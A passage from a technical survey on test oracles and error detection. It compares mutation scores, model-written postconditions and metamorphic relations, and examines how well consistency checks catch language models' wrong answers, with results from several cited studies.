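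A standard tool produced 1,250 ordinary mutants of the same programs. Only 15 of the 292, or 5.14%, had the same code as one of these ordinary mutants. Three categories, with 159 mutants between them, had no overlap. One of those categories consists of changes to settings, such as the noise level a statistical model assumes.

The low overlap follows largely from the definitions. An edit counts as semantic if it replaces one function with another, needs knowledge of the field, or changes the type of algorithm, and the standard tool was built to make local changes without such knowledge. Different edits can also have similar effects on behaviour. For example, a relation that catches a constant changed from 10 to 9 may well catch the same constant changed to 8. The 5.14% measures only overlap in code, so showing that ordinary mutants misrepresent a relation's strength would require comparing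 kill rates on the two pools.

Li and colleagues then tested relations for each of the five properties on all 12 programs, giving 60 combinations. In 12 of these, the relations were about the property that the mutants were meant to break. The average score was 0.275 for these matched combinations and 0.061 for the other 48. The score works like an ordinary mutation score, so the matched relations killed, on average, a little over a quarter of the mutants meant to break their property.

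The difference is in the expected direction but uncertain. Li and colleagues measured it with Cliff's delta, which is the probability that a randomly chosen matched score is higher than an unmatched one, minus the probability that it is lower. Before the experiment, they set 0.474 as the threshold for a large effect. The result was 0.314, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.014 to 0.622. Their simulations suggest that even if the true effect had been exactly 0.474, an experiment of this size would have met the threshold only 49% of the time. Their other three preregistered hypotheses also failed.

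In 45 of the 60 combinations, the relations caught no mutants. Often the relation described a general trend with a wide tolerance, and the mutant's output stayed within it. One mutant trained a neural network for at most 5 steps instead of 1,000 and still satisfied the relation for its main property.

Two other cases show that the tolerance can make a check accept faulty results or reject correct ones. A bug in the Python library NumPy set the last binary digit of every random number in one format to zero, and the faulty numbers passed checks on their average, range and distribution shape. A correctly trained neural network should have returned zero at a boundary but returned 0.0005. A tolerance of 0.0001 rejects this network and a tolerance of 0.001 accepts it, but the looser tolerance would also accept a real fault of the same size.

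Li and colleagues also looked at 34 cases of real defects. Relations designed for the property in question detected all 30 of the defects in the reported comparison, while generic and random relations missed most of them. The perfect score means little by itself, because a case qualified only if a relation of the right kind could detect the defect. It is more useful to compare these results with those for mutants, where the designed relations killed only about 10 percentage points more than generic ones from the literature. Stripped-down versions of the designed relations killed nearly as many mutants but often missed the real defect. Relations with similar mutation scores can therefore differ greatly in how well they detect the error someone cares about.

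### Metamorphic Coverage, a cheaper proxy

Mutation testing takes a lot of computing time because every test has to run on every mutant. In 2025, Jinsheng Ba and others proposed Metamorphic Coverage, a substitute that needs no mutants. Li and colleagues describe it as counting the parts of a program that run for only one of the two inputs in a metamorphic test. A faulty line that runs for only one input is more likely to break the relation, because a faulty line that runs for both may distort both outputs in the same way. This agrees with earlier work that Liu and colleagues cite, in which good relations made the program behave very differently on the two inputs.

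Ba's team validated the measure on metamorphic testing methods for database systems, compilers and constraint solvers. Of 64 bugs that these methods had found, 50 were in code that the measure counts. The measure also tracked the number of bugs found more closely than line coverage did, and it took hundreds of times less computing than mutation testing. But because the methods had caught all 64 bugs, this test can't show how many wrong outputs the relations miss.

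The power method shows how the proxy can fail. For exponents 1 and 2, the correct method runs the same lines, so the count of differing lines is zero. Yet this is one of the pairs on which the relation catches the missing line, because detection there depends on how often the line runs. The measure can also fail in the other direction, since two runs may share little code and still produce wrong outputs that satisfy a weak relation. Metamorphic Coverage can help a tester choose promising pairs of inputs, but it doesn't measure how many wrong answers the relation rejects.

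## Constraints tested on wrong programs written by language models

Endres and colleagues collected wrong programs from a language model's failed attempts at 164 Python problems, rather than by editing correct programs. Their results are the most direct comparison of kinds of invariant on one set of tasks. The models they used in 2023 are now old, but the wrong programs and the conditions are still informative.

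They had two reasons for not using ordinary mutants. A mutant differs from the correct program in only one or two places, while a real wrong program may take a completely different approach. People also introduce subtle bugs by choosing another construct, such as a while loop where a for loop would do, and a fixed list of edits may not cover these bugs.

### The pool and the score

The pool mixes errors GPT-3.5 made naturally with errors it introduced deliberately. Where several programs failed the same tests, Endres and colleagues kept only one, which left between 4 and 233 wrong programs per problem, with a median of 55. An error therefore counts once however often the model made it. The rule is rather crude, though, because different errors can fail the same tests. For example, a program that always returns nothing and one that always returns the wrong number both fail every test, so only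 one of them stays in the pool, even though a type check would reject only the first.

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and StarChat, a smaller open model, then wrote conditions on the output. They worked from the problem description, either alone or with a correct solution. A condition counts as correct if the reference solution satisfies it on every test. In a hand check of 900 conditions, gaps in the tests affected this verdict for only 1.1%.

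The score of a correct condition is the share of wrong programs it rejects, a rate per program like a mutation score.

### Rates by kind of condition

The same 900 conditions, which GPT-4 wrote from the descriptions alone, provide the comparison by kind. "All errors" means natural and seeded errors together.

| Kind of condition | Example | Share of conditions | Natural errors rejected | All errors rejected |
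|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type check | The result is a whole number | 47% | 14% | 27% |
| Arithmetic bound | The result is at least 0 | 31% | 23% | 34% |
| Property of every element | Every character is a letter | 8% | 23% | 44% |
| Property of one element | The first item is even | 13% | 39% | 53% |
| Null check | The result is not empty ("None") | 4% | 40% | 50% |
| Format check | The text starts with "ab" | 11% | 43% | 57% |
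| Container property | The list is longer than the input | 27% | 45% | 57% |
| Implication | If the text has no "A", the result is false | 13% | 58% | 64% |
| Arithmetic equality | The first item is twice the input | 18% | 82% | 89% |

Most of this order makes sense given what plausible wrong answers look like. A program that miscounts the vowels in a word still returns a whole number, usually one that is at least zero, so it usually passes both the type check and the bound. An equality allows only one value, so almost any miscalculation violates it. A count over all possible Python values would have rated the type check very highly, since most values are not whole numbers, but programs written by models rarely return a list when the task calls for a number.

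Many of the problems came with type hints specifying what type to return, which made it easier to avoid returning the wrong type. Type checks would probably reject more wrong programs on tasks where the expected type is less obvious.

Conditions on every element may score low because an empty list always satisfies them, as it has no elements to check. One problem asks for a program that removes from a list every number that occurs more than once, so [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] should become [1, 3, 4]. GPT-4 wrote the correct condition that every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input. A wrong program that always returns an empty list also satisfies this condition.

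A strong equality can amount to a second solution, which may share the mistakes of the program it checks. For a function that multiplies two numbers, the obvious equality is that the result equals their product, which is the whole task. Endres and colleagues noticed that models asked for a full condition often tried to write a complete solution. The 82% is therefore a poor guide to tasks that nobody knows how to solve, where the only equalities available are partial ones, such as "the output has the same sum as the input" for sorting.

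The null check's place in the table looks wrong. Null checks scored 40% and type checks 14%, but a whole number is never None, so a plain null check can't reject a program that a type check for whole numbers accepts.

One likely cause is that the rows cover different problems, because GPT-4 chose which kind of condition to write for each problem, and only about 40 of the 900 conditions contained a null check. Another is that a third of the conditions joined several checks with "and". Nearly half of all conditions contained a type check, but only 16% consisted of a type check alone. If a joined condition's score counts towards every kind of check it contains, the score for null checks includes errors that other checks caught, and a type check alone may reject even fewer than 14% of natural errors.

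### One kind at a time

He, Zhai and Pan (2024) avoided both problems in *Beyond Code Generation*. They used the same 164 tasks but asked the models for one kind of condition at a time and told them not to join checks with "and". For every task, they requested type checks, null checks, equalities and boundary cases, which give the answer for a special input (for example, a product is 0 if either number is 0). They requested the other kinds only where the data allowed, such as string formats for text.

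The pool of wrong programs was weaker. It had 1,293 programs, about eight per task, all containing errors that two small models had inserted on request. Small models also wrote the conditions, and each kind's score combines all the correct conditions from five attempts.

With Gemma 1.1, equalities caught 20% of the errors and type checks caught 21%. These results seem to contradict the earlier ones because Gemma wrote a correct equality for only 56 of the 164 tasks, and every error in the other 108 counted as missed. The last column of the table below removes this effect by assuming that errors are spread evenly over the tasks. The first figure in each cell is for Gemma 1.1 and the second is for Mistral-7B.

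| Kind of condition | Tasks with a correct condition | Errors caught, all tasks tried | Errors caught where a correct condition exists (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null check | 160, 161 of 164 | 12%, 18% | 12%, 19% |
| Type check | 163, 162 of 164 | 21%, 17% | 21%, 17% |
| Arithmetic bound | 49, 53 of 56 | 38%, 41% | 44%, 43% |
| String format | 25, 27 of 30 | 42%, 41% | 50%, 45% |
| Container elements | 36, 47 of 50 | 35%, 45% | 48%, 47% |
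| Container property | 47, 48 of 50 | 43%, 55% | 46%, 57% |
| True-or-false result | 22, 27 of 28 | 44%, 65% | 56%, 67% |
| Boundary case | 164, 158 of 164 | 57%, 56% | 57%, 58% |
| Equality | 56, 93 of 164 | 20%, 39% | 60%, 68% |

Equality is now at the top and type checks are near the bottom, as in the first table. Null checks have dropped to where one would logically expect them. The order in the middle is less certain, because the differences are small and the kinds of constraint cover different tasks. The estimate for equalities may also be too high, since a small model probably finds correct equalities mostly for easy tasks.

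The third column is more useful for someone choosing what to write, because it reflects how often a correct condition is available as well as how strong it is. Boundary cases do best of the four kinds tried on every task. Gemma found correct ones for all 164 tasks, and they caught more than half of the errors. Writing one requires only the answer in an easy case, which people often know even when the general problem is hard.

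### Seeded errors are easier to catch

Every kind of condition in the first table rejected a larger share of errors when the pool included seeded ones. The same was true for all twelve combinations of model and prompt that Endres and colleagues tried. The figures for all errors include the natural ones, so the rates for seeded errors alone must be even higher. For example, if half the pool were seeded, a type check that rejects 14% of natural errors and 27% of all errors would reject 40% of the seeded ones.

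A likely reason is that a model told to make a mistake makes an obvious one. When a model tries to answer correctly and fails, the error comes from a misunderstanding or an overlooked case, and the answer still resembles a correct one.

Seeded errors inflate the scores of weak conditions by the most percentage points, but they matter more for strong conditions under the odds formula. An equality misses 18% of natural errors, so a pass multiplies the odds that a program is correct by 5.6. It misses 11% of all errors, which raises the factor to 9.1. For a type check the factors are 1.2 and 1.4, so a pass is weak evidence of correctness either way.

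Adding seeded errors moves null checks below properties of one element but otherwise hardly changes the ranking. Seeded errors therefore seem good enough for deciding which kind of condition is stronger, at least when the same model produces both sorts of error, but they make a condition seem to stop more wrong answers than it will.

### Stronger conditions are more often false

Endres and colleagues used two styles of prompt. One asked for a condition that covers the function's behaviour, and the other for a simple condition that covers one aspect of it. These are the results when the models saw only the description:

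| Model and prompt | Conditions that are correct | Natural errors rejected by correct ones | All errors rejected by correct ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, fuller | 63% | 81% | 85% |
| GPT-4, simpler | 77% | 40% | 52% |
| GPT-3.5, fuller | 46% | 62% | 72% |
| GPT-3.5, simpler | 55% | 44% | 55% |
| StarChat, fuller | 21% | 13% | 24% |
| StarChat, simpler | 25% | 16% | 24% |

For both GPT models, the fuller conditions rejected far more wrong programs but were false more often. StarChat did not show this trade-off, because with either prompt, most of its correct conditions only checked types.

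One task is to replace single spaces in a text with underscores and longer runs of spaces with a hyphen. GPT-4's fuller condition was meant to express the whole rule, but it is wrong. Its simpler condition, that the result contains no spaces, is true, but a program that just deletes every space also satisfies it.

Other conditions are false because the task description is ambiguous. For the task of removing repeated numbers, GPT-4 also wrote a condition based on a different reading, in which one copy of each repeated number stays. That condition rejects the correct answer [1, 3, 4].

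Whether the extra strength is worth the extra false conditions depends on whether the false ones can be discarded. An experimenter with a reference solution can discard them. For the case without one, suppose that 1,000 programs come from a source that is right 70% of the time, that GPT-4 writes one new condition for each program, and that a false condition rejects every program.

With the fuller conditions, 441 correct programs and 36 wrong ones pass, so 92% of the accepted programs are correct. With the simpler conditions, 539 correct programs and 139 wrong ones pass, so 80% are correct. In both cases, about half of the rejected programs are correct. The fuller conditions therefore make a pass more reliable without making a failure less reliable, but they reject nearly a hundred more correct programs. This assumes that correct conditions are equally strong on easy and hard problems, which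 we can't confirm from the data.

Some conditions are false only for inputs that should never occur. *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) had models also write preconditions, which state what inputs a function may receive. With these preconditions, an automatic verifier raised significantly fewer false alarms and still found 14 real bugs.

Feedback can improve strength and correctness together. *SpecMind* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2026) let a model propose a condition, told it whether the condition held on the tests and what share of mutants it caught, and let it try again. On the same 164 problems, 99.4% of the final conditions were correct, and they caught 89.6% of mutants, 2.5 times the share caught by conditions written in a single attempt.

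One of their examples shows the kind of weak condition that the feedback has to correct. A function should return the largest number in a list that occurs at least as many times as its own value, or −1 if there is none. The model kept writing conditions of the form "the result is −1, or else it has the following properties". Each was true, but a program that always returns −1 satisfies them all. Only a version that also checked that no number qualifies when the result is −1 ruled out that program.

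This method needs tests with known outputs and programs already known to be wrong. The 89.6% is the success rate on the same mutants that guided the search. On FixEval, a collection of faulty and corrected programs that people wrote, the conditions found 1.4 to 2.1 times as many bugs as single-attempt conditions, a clear gain but a smaller one than on the mutants.

### Methods from real projects

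The 164 problems are short exercises with careful descriptions. *POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) instead uses 420 methods from 121 open-source projects, half in Python and half in Java. Zhang and Zhai made some mutants by applying standard rules for small edits, such as changing a comparison or returning nothing. They made others by blanking out a line and having a language model, GPT-4o mini, fill it in with something faulty. They kept the mutants that failed the project's tests without crashing, about 24 per method.

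Their measure is stricter than an average rejection rate because a set of conditions counts as complete only if it is correct and rejects every mutant of the method. If a correct set rejected each of 24 mutants independently with probability 95%, it would be complete only 29% of the time. The two measures also differ in the older experiment, where GPT-4's fuller conditions rejected 85% of wrong programs on average, but only 35% of the conditions rejected them all.

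The table gives the results for one attempt per method, averaged over both languages and three kinds of input. The last three columns show how the share of complete sets changes when some mutants are left out.

| Model | Correct | Complete | Without model-written mutants | Without rule-made mutants | With a random 10% of mutants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 25.5% | 30.9% | 27.7% | 33.1% |
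| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | 20.7% | 29.4% | 22.9% | 29.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 21.4% | 9.4% | 10.5% | 12.8% | 12.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.8% | 5.5% | 6.1% | 6.9% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.0% | 4.4% | 4.8% | 6.2% | 5.9% |

The trade-off between strength and correctness also appears between models. Claude's conditions were correct more often than GPT-5's, but only a third of its correct sets were complete, compared with just over half for GPT-5. Even with five tries, Claude produced at least one correct set for 82% of methods but a complete one for only 29%.

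An all-or-nothing score can only rise or stay the same when mutants are removed, so the rises in the table prove little by themselves, but their sizes are informative. For Claude, removing the model-written mutants had almost the same effect as removing 90% of all mutants at random. For Llama and Gemma, removing the rule-made mutants had an effect of about that size. Each family of mutants contains errors that the other doesn't cover, and which family is harder depends on which model wrote the conditions. Removing the model-written mutants also shrinks GPT-5's lead over Claude from 4.8 points to 1.5.

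Zhang and Zhai describe their measure as stable because leaving out a random half of the model-written mutants changed scores by about one point at most. But this only shows that they used enough mutants of the kinds they tested, not whether a third kind of error would lower the scores again.

They also looked at what the incomplete sets had missed. In 78% of 50 sampled cases, the conditions said too little about the returned value, often just its type, a rough range or a special case. For a function that computes the distance between two points, Claude's conditions required a decimal number that is at least zero, and zero exactly when the points are the same. One mutant added 1 to the sum of squares whenever the points differed, so it gave 5.10 instead of 5 for the points (0, 0) and (3, 4), and it passed. GPT-5's complete set rejected it by recalculating the distance. (Doubling all the coordinates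 should double the distance, and this relation would also have caught the mutant without anyone knowing the formula.)

In a sample of 50 incorrect conditions, 54% misused the specification language rather than making a false claim about the method, and 34% required something that neither the code nor the comments supported. In one of the latter, a method's comments included the warning "doesn't handle signed values", and Claude wrongly inferred that the result could never be negative. When GPT-5 was given both code and comments, a short guide to the language raised its share of correct sets from 52% to 77%, but its share of complete sets only from 30% to 40%.

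The choice of input also mattered more than it had for the short exercises. GPT-5's conditions were complete for 18% of methods when it saw only the comments, compared with 29% when it saw only the code. For the 164 exercises, adding a correct solution to GPT-4's input had made no significant difference. The comments in real projects are probably less thorough than the exercise descriptions, so a model that can't see the code has less information. An independent check has to be derived without the code, because a condition derived from faulty code may describe the fault.

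Every method in the benchmark has a complete set of conditions. A model wrote about two thirds of these sets, and experts wrote the rest. Zhang and Zhai excluded 87 of 297 Python methods and 24 of 234 Java methods because even the experts couldn't readily write a complete set for them. Some of the excluded methods only print messages, and some return a sequence that a check would use up by reading it. One flips bits of a message at random, and no condition on a single run can check whether it flips them at the right rate. The benchmark's scores therefore leave out tasks where conditions on a single answer work worst.

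Mo, Ulfat and colleagues (2026), in *PROGRESS*, had a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, write properties for large Java systems from documentation and surrounding code, and then searched for inputs that violate them. They caught 328 of 562 planted bugs, or 58%. The search was important because many properties apply only to inputs of a special form, and can't reject a program unless it is tested on such inputs. Of 150 of these properties, ordinary random testing found suitable inputs for 18, and the guided search found them for 70.

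### Bugs that programmers made

Except for FixEval, the pools so far consist of errors made by models or generated by rules. Endres and colleagues also used Defects4J, a collection of historical bugs in Java projects, each with the faulty and the repaired code. For the 525 bugs they could run, GPT-4 and StarChat wrote ten conditions per affected method from the comments and ten more when shown the faulty code. A condition caught a bug if it held on the repaired version and failed on the faulty one.

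Together, the conditions caught 64 of the 525 bugs, or 12%. GPT-4's conditions caught 35 when it wrote them from the comments alone and 47 when it also saw the faulty code. These shares are far below the 52% of wrong programs that its simple conditions rejected on the exercises, even though each bug was tested against many conditions. One reason is that at most 39% of GPT-4's conditions were correct, compared with 77% on the exercises. The bugs are also probably subtler, since experienced programmers wrote them and didn't notice them at first. The 12% is still generous in one respect, because identifying the correct conditions requires the repaired code.

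Some of the successful conditions belonged to kinds that score poorly on average. Bounds, for example, are strong checks if the likely error crosses them. A method for wrapping text produced lines that were too long, and GPT-4 caught the error with the condition that no line exceeds the requested width. Another method could return a negative starting value for a search where only positive ones make sense, and the condition "the result is at least 0" was enough to catch that.

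The conditions also caught different bugs than other methods did. TOGA, a system that predicts the expected outcome of individual tests, caught 42 of the same 525 bugs, and only 5 were among the 64 that the conditions caught. Most of the bugs TOGA caught were in programs that stopped with an error when they shouldn't have, or didn't when they should have. The conditions usually miss such bugs because they describe only the results of runs that finish.

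Daikon, an older tool, infers conditions by recording values as a program runs and finding what is always true of them. On the 101 bugs that TOGA or the models' conditions had caught, it produced a condition that separated the faulty version from the repaired one in only three cases, and two of those conditions were false. For the method with the negative starting value, Daikon's condition was that the result is always about 1.0 or 1.5, because those were the values in the recorded runs. This condition rejects the bug, but it also rejects most of the correct values that "at least 0" accepts.

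## Relations between answers tested on language models' own mistakes

A person can check little about a single answer to a question such as "Which city is the capital of Australia?" beyond whether it names a city. Asking a model several related questions gives the person more to check, as in the World Cup example from Fluri and colleagues. Paraphrases of a question have the same true answer, and the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1.

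### Chess, forecasts and bail

In 2023 Fluri and colleagues tested such relations on three kinds of task where they could not check the answers directly. For forecasting, they scored the inconsistency of each set of related answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 0 to 1, and counted a score above 0.2 as a strong violation.

| Relation | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of opposite events add up to 1 | 53% | 11% |
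| Paraphrases get the same probability | 31% | 13% |
| Forecasts for later years move the right way (a world record can't get worse) | 42% | 16% |
| P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A), which is Bayes' rule | 69% | 59% |

GPT-4 improved least on Bayes' rule, and Fluri and colleagues took this as a sign that complicated relations may keep exposing failures as models get better. But the relations are scored on different scales. The score for opposite events is the size of the discrepancy, while the score for Bayes' rule is the square root of the discrepancy, so a discrepancy of 0.04 already reaches the threshold.

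The chess test also included positions with only one legal move. Playing a forced move should not change the engine's score, but the score changed by more than 0.05 in 6.3% of these positions. Letting the engine search eight times as far cut the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. In the legal test, GPT-3.5 decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. For 78 of them (5%), it refused bail but then granted it when the suspect's criminal record was made worse.

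These percentages are violation rates, meaning the share of tests that fail.

### Violation rates and false-acceptance rates

Unlike a violation rate, a false-acceptance rate requires labels (known correct answers). Suppose three models answer the same 100 questions, each followed by a paraphrase, and correct answers always satisfy the relation.

| Model | Wrong answers | Wrong answers with a violation | Violation rate | False-acceptance rate | Accepted answers that are correct |
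|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 | 30% | 25% | 86% |
| B | 10 | 2 | 2% | 80% | 92% |
| C | 40 | 2 | 2% | 95% | 61% |

Model B has a lower violation rate than model A but a higher false-acceptance rate. B is the better model, but the check rules out only a fifth of its wrong answers. C has the same violation rate as B but four times as many wrong answers, so the two can't be told apart without labels.

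The connection is

violation rate = share of answers that are wrong × (1 − false-acceptance rate).

### Thirty-six relations on four language tasks

The largest labelled test is in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, which applied 36 relations to GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2. The models answered questions about a passage, decided whether one sentence follows from another, scored how positive a text is, and identified how two things in a text are related.

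On average, 18% of the tests produced a violation. The rate was 10% for changing capital letters in a question, 17% for paraphrases and 21% for typos. It was 39% for removing keywords, which should change the answer. The highest rate was 80%, for swapping the two things in a one-way relation, which should reverse the answer.

One of the relations that almost never failed requires that if A implies B and B implies C, then A does not contradict C. Its violation rate rounds to zero, though 27% of the models' first answers in those tests were wrong. The relation rules out only one of three possible answers, so it's very easy to satisfy.

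In *LLMORPH*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026) give an example of a violation. They told GPT-4o that the area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque, and asked which features glaciers form. It correctly answered "unknown", since the text doesn't say. After they added random spaces to the input, it answered "cirque".

In this example, the first answer is right and the second is wrong. The larger study had labels only for first answers. The last two columns below are calculated from that study's published counts, which are rounded to whole percentages.

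| Task | First answers wrong | Violation rate | Wrong first answers that passed | Right first answers that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | 24% | 12% | 88% | 88% |
| Whether a sentence follows | 29% | 17% | 79% | 82% |
| How positive a text is | 18% | 25% | 72% | 73% |
| Naming a relation | 87% | 32% | 66% | 69% |

Wrong first answers passed almost as often as right ones, so by the odds formula, passing a typical one of these relations provides hardly any evidence that the first answer is correct.

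The relations look better if the aim is to find an error in either answer. About 56% of the tests with at least one wrong answer passed, assuming every violation was a real error. The true figure is higher because many violations were false alarms.

The labels for the last task are also doubtful. David Bowie could be the "singer" or the "author" of "Space Oddity", but the label allows only one of these, which helps explain why 87% of the answers count as wrong. The study's figures for single relations don't always agree. For one swapping relation, the study states a violation rate of 6%, but its comparison with the labels implies 49%. The figures by task and by model are more consistent.

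GPT-4 had the lowest violation rate of the three models, at 14%, compared with 18% for Llama and 21% for Hermes. But 81% of its wrong first answers passed, compared with 78% for Llama and 72% for Hermes. Models A and B showed the same pattern.

Cho and colleagues report that between 0% and 70% of the violations they checked by hand were false alarms, depending on the relation and task. The most common cause was changing the input too much or too little. For instance, a tool for adding spelling mistakes turned "capital" into "apitpul", which a model could hardly be expected to recognise. In the task with questions about a passage, 31% of false alarms arose because the software did not recognise two ways of saying that the answer is unknown.

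Randomness explains only part of the violations. When the researchers repeated every failed test until they had ten runs of each, 62% failed in more than half of the runs and 28% failed in all ten.

### Restating the answer

A relation can also start from the answer. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called MetaQA. Suppose a model answers that baseball is the most popular sport in Japan. MetaQA has the same model write several sentences that mean the same thing and several that mean the opposite, then asks it about each one separately. The model should confirm "The sport with the highest popularity in Japan is baseball" and reject "The most popular sport in Japan is not baseball". If at least half of the replies are not the expected ones, with "not sure" counted as half a wrong reply, MetaQA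 classifies the original answer as wrong.

Yang and colleagues tested this on three sets of questions with known answers. TruthfulQA's questions are about common misconceptions, HotpotQA's require combining several facts, and FreshQA's are about facts that may change. Precision is the share of rejected answers that are wrong. Recall is the rejection rate, the share of wrong answers that the method rejects.

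| Model and questions | Precision | Recall | False-acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, TruthfulQA | 74% | 46% | 54% |
| GPT-4o, HotpotQA | 76% | 58% | 42% |
| GPT-4o, FreshQA | 60% | 47% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5, TruthfulQA | 57% | 55% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 71% | 73% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5, FreshQA | 57% | 79% | 21% |

The false-acceptance rate is higher for the stronger model on all three sets. The FreshQA figures are the least certain, because that set had only 155 questions and GPT-4o got about 17% of them wrong.

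Answers that passed were still more likely to be correct than answers overall. GPT-4o answered 82% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly, and the precision and recall imply that 89% of the answers that passed were correct. The share rises from 72% to 85% for HotpotQA and from 83% to 90% for FreshQA.

MetaQA also did better than SelfCheckGPT, an earlier method that asks the same question several times and compares the answers. With GPT-4o, SelfCheckGPT missed between 54% and 78% of wrong answers. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the model often repeating a wrong answer when asked the same question again, though it may not confirm that answer when it is reworded.

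### Errors that stay the same

If a model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it will probably say so however the question is worded. It will also say that Canberra is not the capital, and it may put the probability that Sydney is the capital at 95% and the probability that it isn't at 5%. These answers all come from one mistake, so they are consistent with each other, just as the zero function satisfied the linearity test. A relation can catch the mistake only if it involves something else the model has learned, for example that the Australian parliament meets in Canberra.

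By contrast, a model that slips halfway through a calculation may get it right the next time or make a different mistake, so its answers disagree.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, separated the two kinds of error. They recorded a model's most likely answer to a question, then drew 15 more with some randomness. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same, and inconsistent otherwise. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions.

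Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of larger models' mistakes, so the same check comparing repeated answers should have a higher false-acceptance rate for a larger model.

Tan and colleagues also compared ways of detecting each kind of error, using four models with between 7 and 14 billion parameters. They scored each detector by the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing scores 50%.

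| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement in meaning among ten answers | 82–92% | 36–54% |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 67–85% | 53–75% |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 86–96% | 75–86% |

The result in the first row follows partly from the definition. Tan and colleagues selected the self-consistent errors for having no disagreement, so a detector that looks for disagreement has none to detect. It can score below 50% because some right answers vary. The other two rows are more informative because those detectors still do worse even though they don't compare repeated answers.

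A second model helps detect self-consistent errors because it may have learned different things. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Giving the trained classifier a second model's internal activity as an additional input improved its score on self-consistent errors for all four models. The overlap may be larger among newer models, though, since accurate models tend to share more of their errors.

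### What reasoning does to errors

That experiment can't show what makes errors more consistent, because its models differ in more than size. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, isolated one cause by using Qwen3 models, which can answer directly or write out their reasoning first with the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Althoubi drew eight answers per question in each mode, from two model sizes on five benchmarks.

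He then calculated the probability that two wrong answers to the same question are identical. If a model gives n wrong answers to a question, and n_a of them are the particular answer a, this probability is

sum over a of n_a(n_a − 1) ÷ n(n − 1).

For example, if five of the eight answers are wrong, and three of those are identical while the other two differ from them and from each other, the probability is (3 × 2) ÷ (5 × 4), or 30%.

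Reasoning raised the average probability that two wrong answers to a question agree in all ten combinations of model and benchmark. For the smaller model, it rose from 38% to 51% on MATH-500 mathematics problems and from 65% to 77% on GPQA. Each GPQA question has four options, so two random wrong guesses would agree only 33% of the time. Reasoning also changes which questions the model gets wrong, so Althoubi repeated the comparison using only questions with at least two wrong answers in both modes. Reasoning still raised the probability in all nine combinations with enough such questions.

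Reasoning also made the models more accurate. Averaged over the ten combinations, the share of questions on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37% to 14%. The models made fewer errors but repeated them more often, as in the change from A to B.

These figures come from repeating the same question, and a relation that changes the question can expose more mistakes. Althoubi describes work by Ding in which part of the agreement on multiple-choice questions came from the options' positions rather than their content. When Ding shuffled the options, the majority answer's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%. Shuffling can reveal a model's preference for the second option, but it can't reveal that the model has learned a false fact.

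Many errors change with the wording. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested 13 models on paraphrased questions and found that they switched between right and wrong answers on up to 23% of questions or slightly more, though their overall accuracy usually changed little. They often got at least one version right. Paraphrasing can catch such errors. But *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that models gave the same answer to all six versions of about 70% to 85% of multiple-choice questions, and some of those answers were wrong.

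### Whether consistent models are more accurate

Even if a relation misses most wrong answers, its violation rate might still show which of two models is better. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested this with ten rules of probability. The study used eight language models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, on questions whose outcomes were known by the time of analysis. One set came from forecasting websites and the other from news articles.

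The Brier score measures accuracy as the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The table shows the correlation across forecasters between the average size of the violations and the Brier score. A correlation of 1 would mean that more inconsistent forecasters were always less accurate, in exact proportion. The last column shows whether always answering 50% would satisfy the rule.

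| Rule | Website questions | News questions | Always 50% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) | 0.78 | 0.75 | no |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 | no |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 | no |
| Limits on P(A and B) | 0.68 | 0.54 | yes |
| If A implies B, P(A) is at most P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 | yes |
| Paraphrases | 0.57 | 0.13 | yes |
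| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 | yes |
| P(A) as an average over B and not B | 0.20 | −0.11 | yes |
| Limits on P(A or B) | 0.14 | −0.24 | yes |
| Opposite events | 0.60 | −0.36 | yes |

On the news questions, the three rules that a constant 50% forecast would break have the three highest correlations, while the seven it would satisfy have correlations that average close to zero. A likely reason is that a forecaster that stays near 50% because it doesn't know the answers looks consistent under those seven rules. The pattern is weaker on the website questions, and with so few forecasters, some of these correlations could easily be due to chance.

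Better models may also simply be more consistent and more accurate. Paleka and colleagues compared their results with the models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Those error rates correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 and 0.38 on the two sets, while violations of all ten rules together correlated with it at 0.62 and 0.49. With a second measure of violations, the correlations for the ten rules were 0.85 and 0.66.

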